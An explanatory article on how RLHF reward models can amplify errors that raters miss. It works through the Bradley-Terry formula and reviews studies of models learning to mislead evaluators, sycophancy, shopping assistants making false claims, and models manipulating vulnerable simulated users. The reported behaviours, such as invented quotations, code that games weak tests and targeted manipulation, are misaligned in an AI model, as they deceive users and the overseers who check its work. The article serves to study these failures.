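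A choice reveals only which answer won, so developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the authors of a 1952 paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it in this form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

- P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B.
- a is the score of answer A, and b is the score of answer B.
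- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time. Elo ratings work the same way on a different scale. The difference in scores can also be calculated from the chance of winning, because it equals the log-odds of winning.

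*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that developers fit the reward model to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They adjust the model's scores until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has rated.

The formula allows for unreliable raters. Random mistakes bring the win rates closer to 50%, but the better answer still wins more often. Errors hidden by good writing are a bigger problem because they make raters' mistakes all favor the same answer, and collecting more ratings does not cancel those mistakes out.

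In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula for the ideal result of this step. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β (beta) is how strongly training favors high scores.

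### A worked example

Suppose that raters compare a wrong, well-written answer with a correct, plain one. In the Stack Overflow study, programmers missed errors 39% of the time, and in the Reddit study, clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time. For illustration, assume that raters miss the error at the first rate, and that those who miss it prefer the well-written answer at the second.

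In 100 comparisons, raters miss the error 39 times and choose the wrong answer in 79% of those cases, or about 31 times. In the other 61, they notice the error and choose the correct answer. The correct answer therefore wins about 69% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula still gives it a score about 0.8 points higher than the wrong one.

The wrong answer would win more than half the time only if raters missed more than about 64% of the errors, because the miss rate multiplied by 0.79 would have to exceed 0.5.

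These numbers come from different people judging different subjects, so the result is not an estimate for any real chatbot. The 79% probably overstates the effect of writing alone, because ChatGPT's answers to the Reddit questions also contained more useful information than the physicians' did. But the example assumes that everyone who notices an error rejects the answer. If one in ten of them chose it anyway, raters would choose the wrong answer 37% of the time.

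### Why the average misleads

Miss rates can vary widely between questions and still average 39%. Suppose raters miss 8% of the errors on half of the questions and 70% on the other half. The wrong answer still wins 31% of all comparisons, but it wins 6% on the first half and 55% on the second.

Now suppose that the model can give just these two answers to each question, that it starts by giving the wrong one 20% of the time, and that β is 5:

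| | Errors easy to see | Errors hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 8% | 70% |
| Comparisons won by the wrong answer | 6% | 55% |
| Wrong answer's score minus the correct one's | −2.7 | +0.2 |
| Wrong answers before training | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers after training | almost 0% | about 40% |

The model still answers about 20% of all questions wrongly, but nearly all the remaining errors are the kind raters usually miss. Raters now miss 70% of its wrong answers, up from 39%, although no rater has become less careful. If β were 10, the model would answer about 65% of the hard-to-check questions wrongly, and its overall error rate would rise to about a third.

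In real training, a reward model learns patterns across questions instead of scoring each question separately. If it learns from the easy questions what correct answers tend to look like, it may score the hard ones better than the raters could. But if it learns that raters usually prefer confident, well-organized answers, it may reward those qualities on every question.

Shapira and colleagues found such a split in real reward models when they studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In their analysis, weak training pressure makes agreement more common on a question if answers that agree with the user score higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. They also show that training can do little to amplify an error the model almost never made before training.

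One test used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favored it and less common on the rest. A reward model that favors the truth on most questions can still push a model toward errors on many others.

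The answers in this test differed in whether they agreed with the user, not in how well they were written. But the result supports the worked example's main point, that the direction of the reward can vary from question to question.

Averaging over users can hide the same problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A check of randomly sampled conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

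### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of automatic tests, 34 on average.

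The researchers trained models on three rewards. For the stories, they fitted one reward model to people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and a more general one to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

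They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The two groups judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written each answer, and were paid more for correct judgments.

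| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the models' correctness barely improved. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss would have. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise did not come from the trained model failing on different questions. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they weren't less careful with them.

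After training, both miss rates for stories are above 64%, the point at which the reward in the worked example changes sign. But that threshold assumes a choice between two answers, and these evaluators judged one answer at a time.

After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one option but ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with invented quotations or statistics that evaluators found convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of figures the model had made up.

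The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure. Evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the model's wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly organized, and evaluators could easily find the mistake.

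### Flaws in the experiment

Many researchers have cited this study as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, because they examined the study's code and found that it did not use ordinary preference training.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code usually cut them to a small part of their length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story, so they could not reliably reward the correct choice. When the model also lacked the information to determine the answer, it could improve its score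 only by making its argument sound better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original settings, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, roughly as before. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the score rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or the added reasoning may also have affected whether training made it less accurate.

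The researchers found less serious problems in the programming task. Their code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat this part of the experiment.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This reasonably describes a lay rater judging medical advice, who has nothing to check it against. It is a weaker reason for hiding the story from the model that had to answer, since a commercial chatbot often has the knowledge it needs.

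Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would find their more accurate model's remaining errors easier or harder to catch. The evaluators in the original study were misled, but that study doesn't show how often properly run preference training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models.

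### Shopping assistants and a ChatGPT update

Other experiments have found that training for satisfaction can make a model less truthful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. A larger language model, playing the customer, compared conversations and chose the more satisfying one. As training continued, the customer's satisfaction rose, but the purchases became worse. For instance, an assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it when neither did.

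The researchers also trained an assistant on comparisons that the simulated customer made after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. They then tested both assistants on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
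| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so their immediate ratings gave no hint of which one had given better advice.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured false claims by models from the same project. When the assistant had no information about the feature a customer wanted, the original model said 20.9% of the time that the product had it, compared with 84.5% after training on immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

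The effect can be even stronger if the reward is persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In one test with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose such a reward for a chatbot, but the experiment shows what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on the truth.

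OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and the update turned out to be too sycophantic. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, the company said its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

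Shapira and colleagues expect training to make a model more sycophantic if the people who asked the questions rate the answers than if hired raters do. They suggest that people who share the mistaken belief in a question are more likely to favor an answer that agrees with it, but they haven't tested their prediction about training.

Training after the initial stage doesn't always make a model more agreeable. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama with the same base model but different later training. Sycophantic agreement was about ten times less common in the newer version. In another pair of models, Mistral and Zephyr, preference training made it 3.6 times more common. The results depend on what developers reward, although the Llama comparison can't show which part of Meta's new training made the difference.

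### Expert raters, automatic checks and reference answers

The strongest objection to the worked example is that developers don't have to rely on lay ratings. For some tasks, they can reward a model for passing automatic tests, matching an answer that people have checked carefully, or satisfying experts.

Wen and colleagues provide some direct evidence that this helps. In another experiment, they rewarded models for giving the known right answers to the story questions and for writing programs that passed the full tests. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The training method was the same, so the weaker rewards were at least partly responsible for the original result.

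An automatic check can accept wrong answers as correct if it doesn't cover enough. The programming model that misled the students had also trained on automatic tests, but only the two easiest ones for each problem. It learned to pass simple tests without solving more of the problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) investigates this weakness in training on automatic checks.

Reference answers require slow human work before training begins. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct answer to each story question. Wen and colleagues consider judgments by experts with unlimited time too expensive for large-scale training. Expert raters who work quickly are cheaper, but they miss errors too, as the Stack Overflow programmers did. Expertise would help raters miss fewer errors on many questions, but on some questions the errors would still be hard to see.

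Another option is to replace the raters with a language model or a set of written rules, which Shapira and colleagues see as a way to avoid inheriting people's biases. But the customer in the shopping experiments was a language model, and it rewarded false claims because it had no information about the products' features. Its feedback became much more useful once it received information about how the purchase had turned out. The rater was a language model in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra information.

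Developers could also keep the human ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. To apply the penalty, developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with them, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

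The published experiments show that better training signals work when someone can establish the right answer. They don't show how much weight companies give to lay ratings, experts and automatic checks when training today's commercial chatbots. In its account, OpenAI says only that user ratings were one signal among several in 2025. Ratings are easiest to replace in programming and mathematics, because software can run a program or check a proof. Medical, legal and emotional advice is much harder to check automatically. Its results may take months to appear, and the person who asked may never report them.
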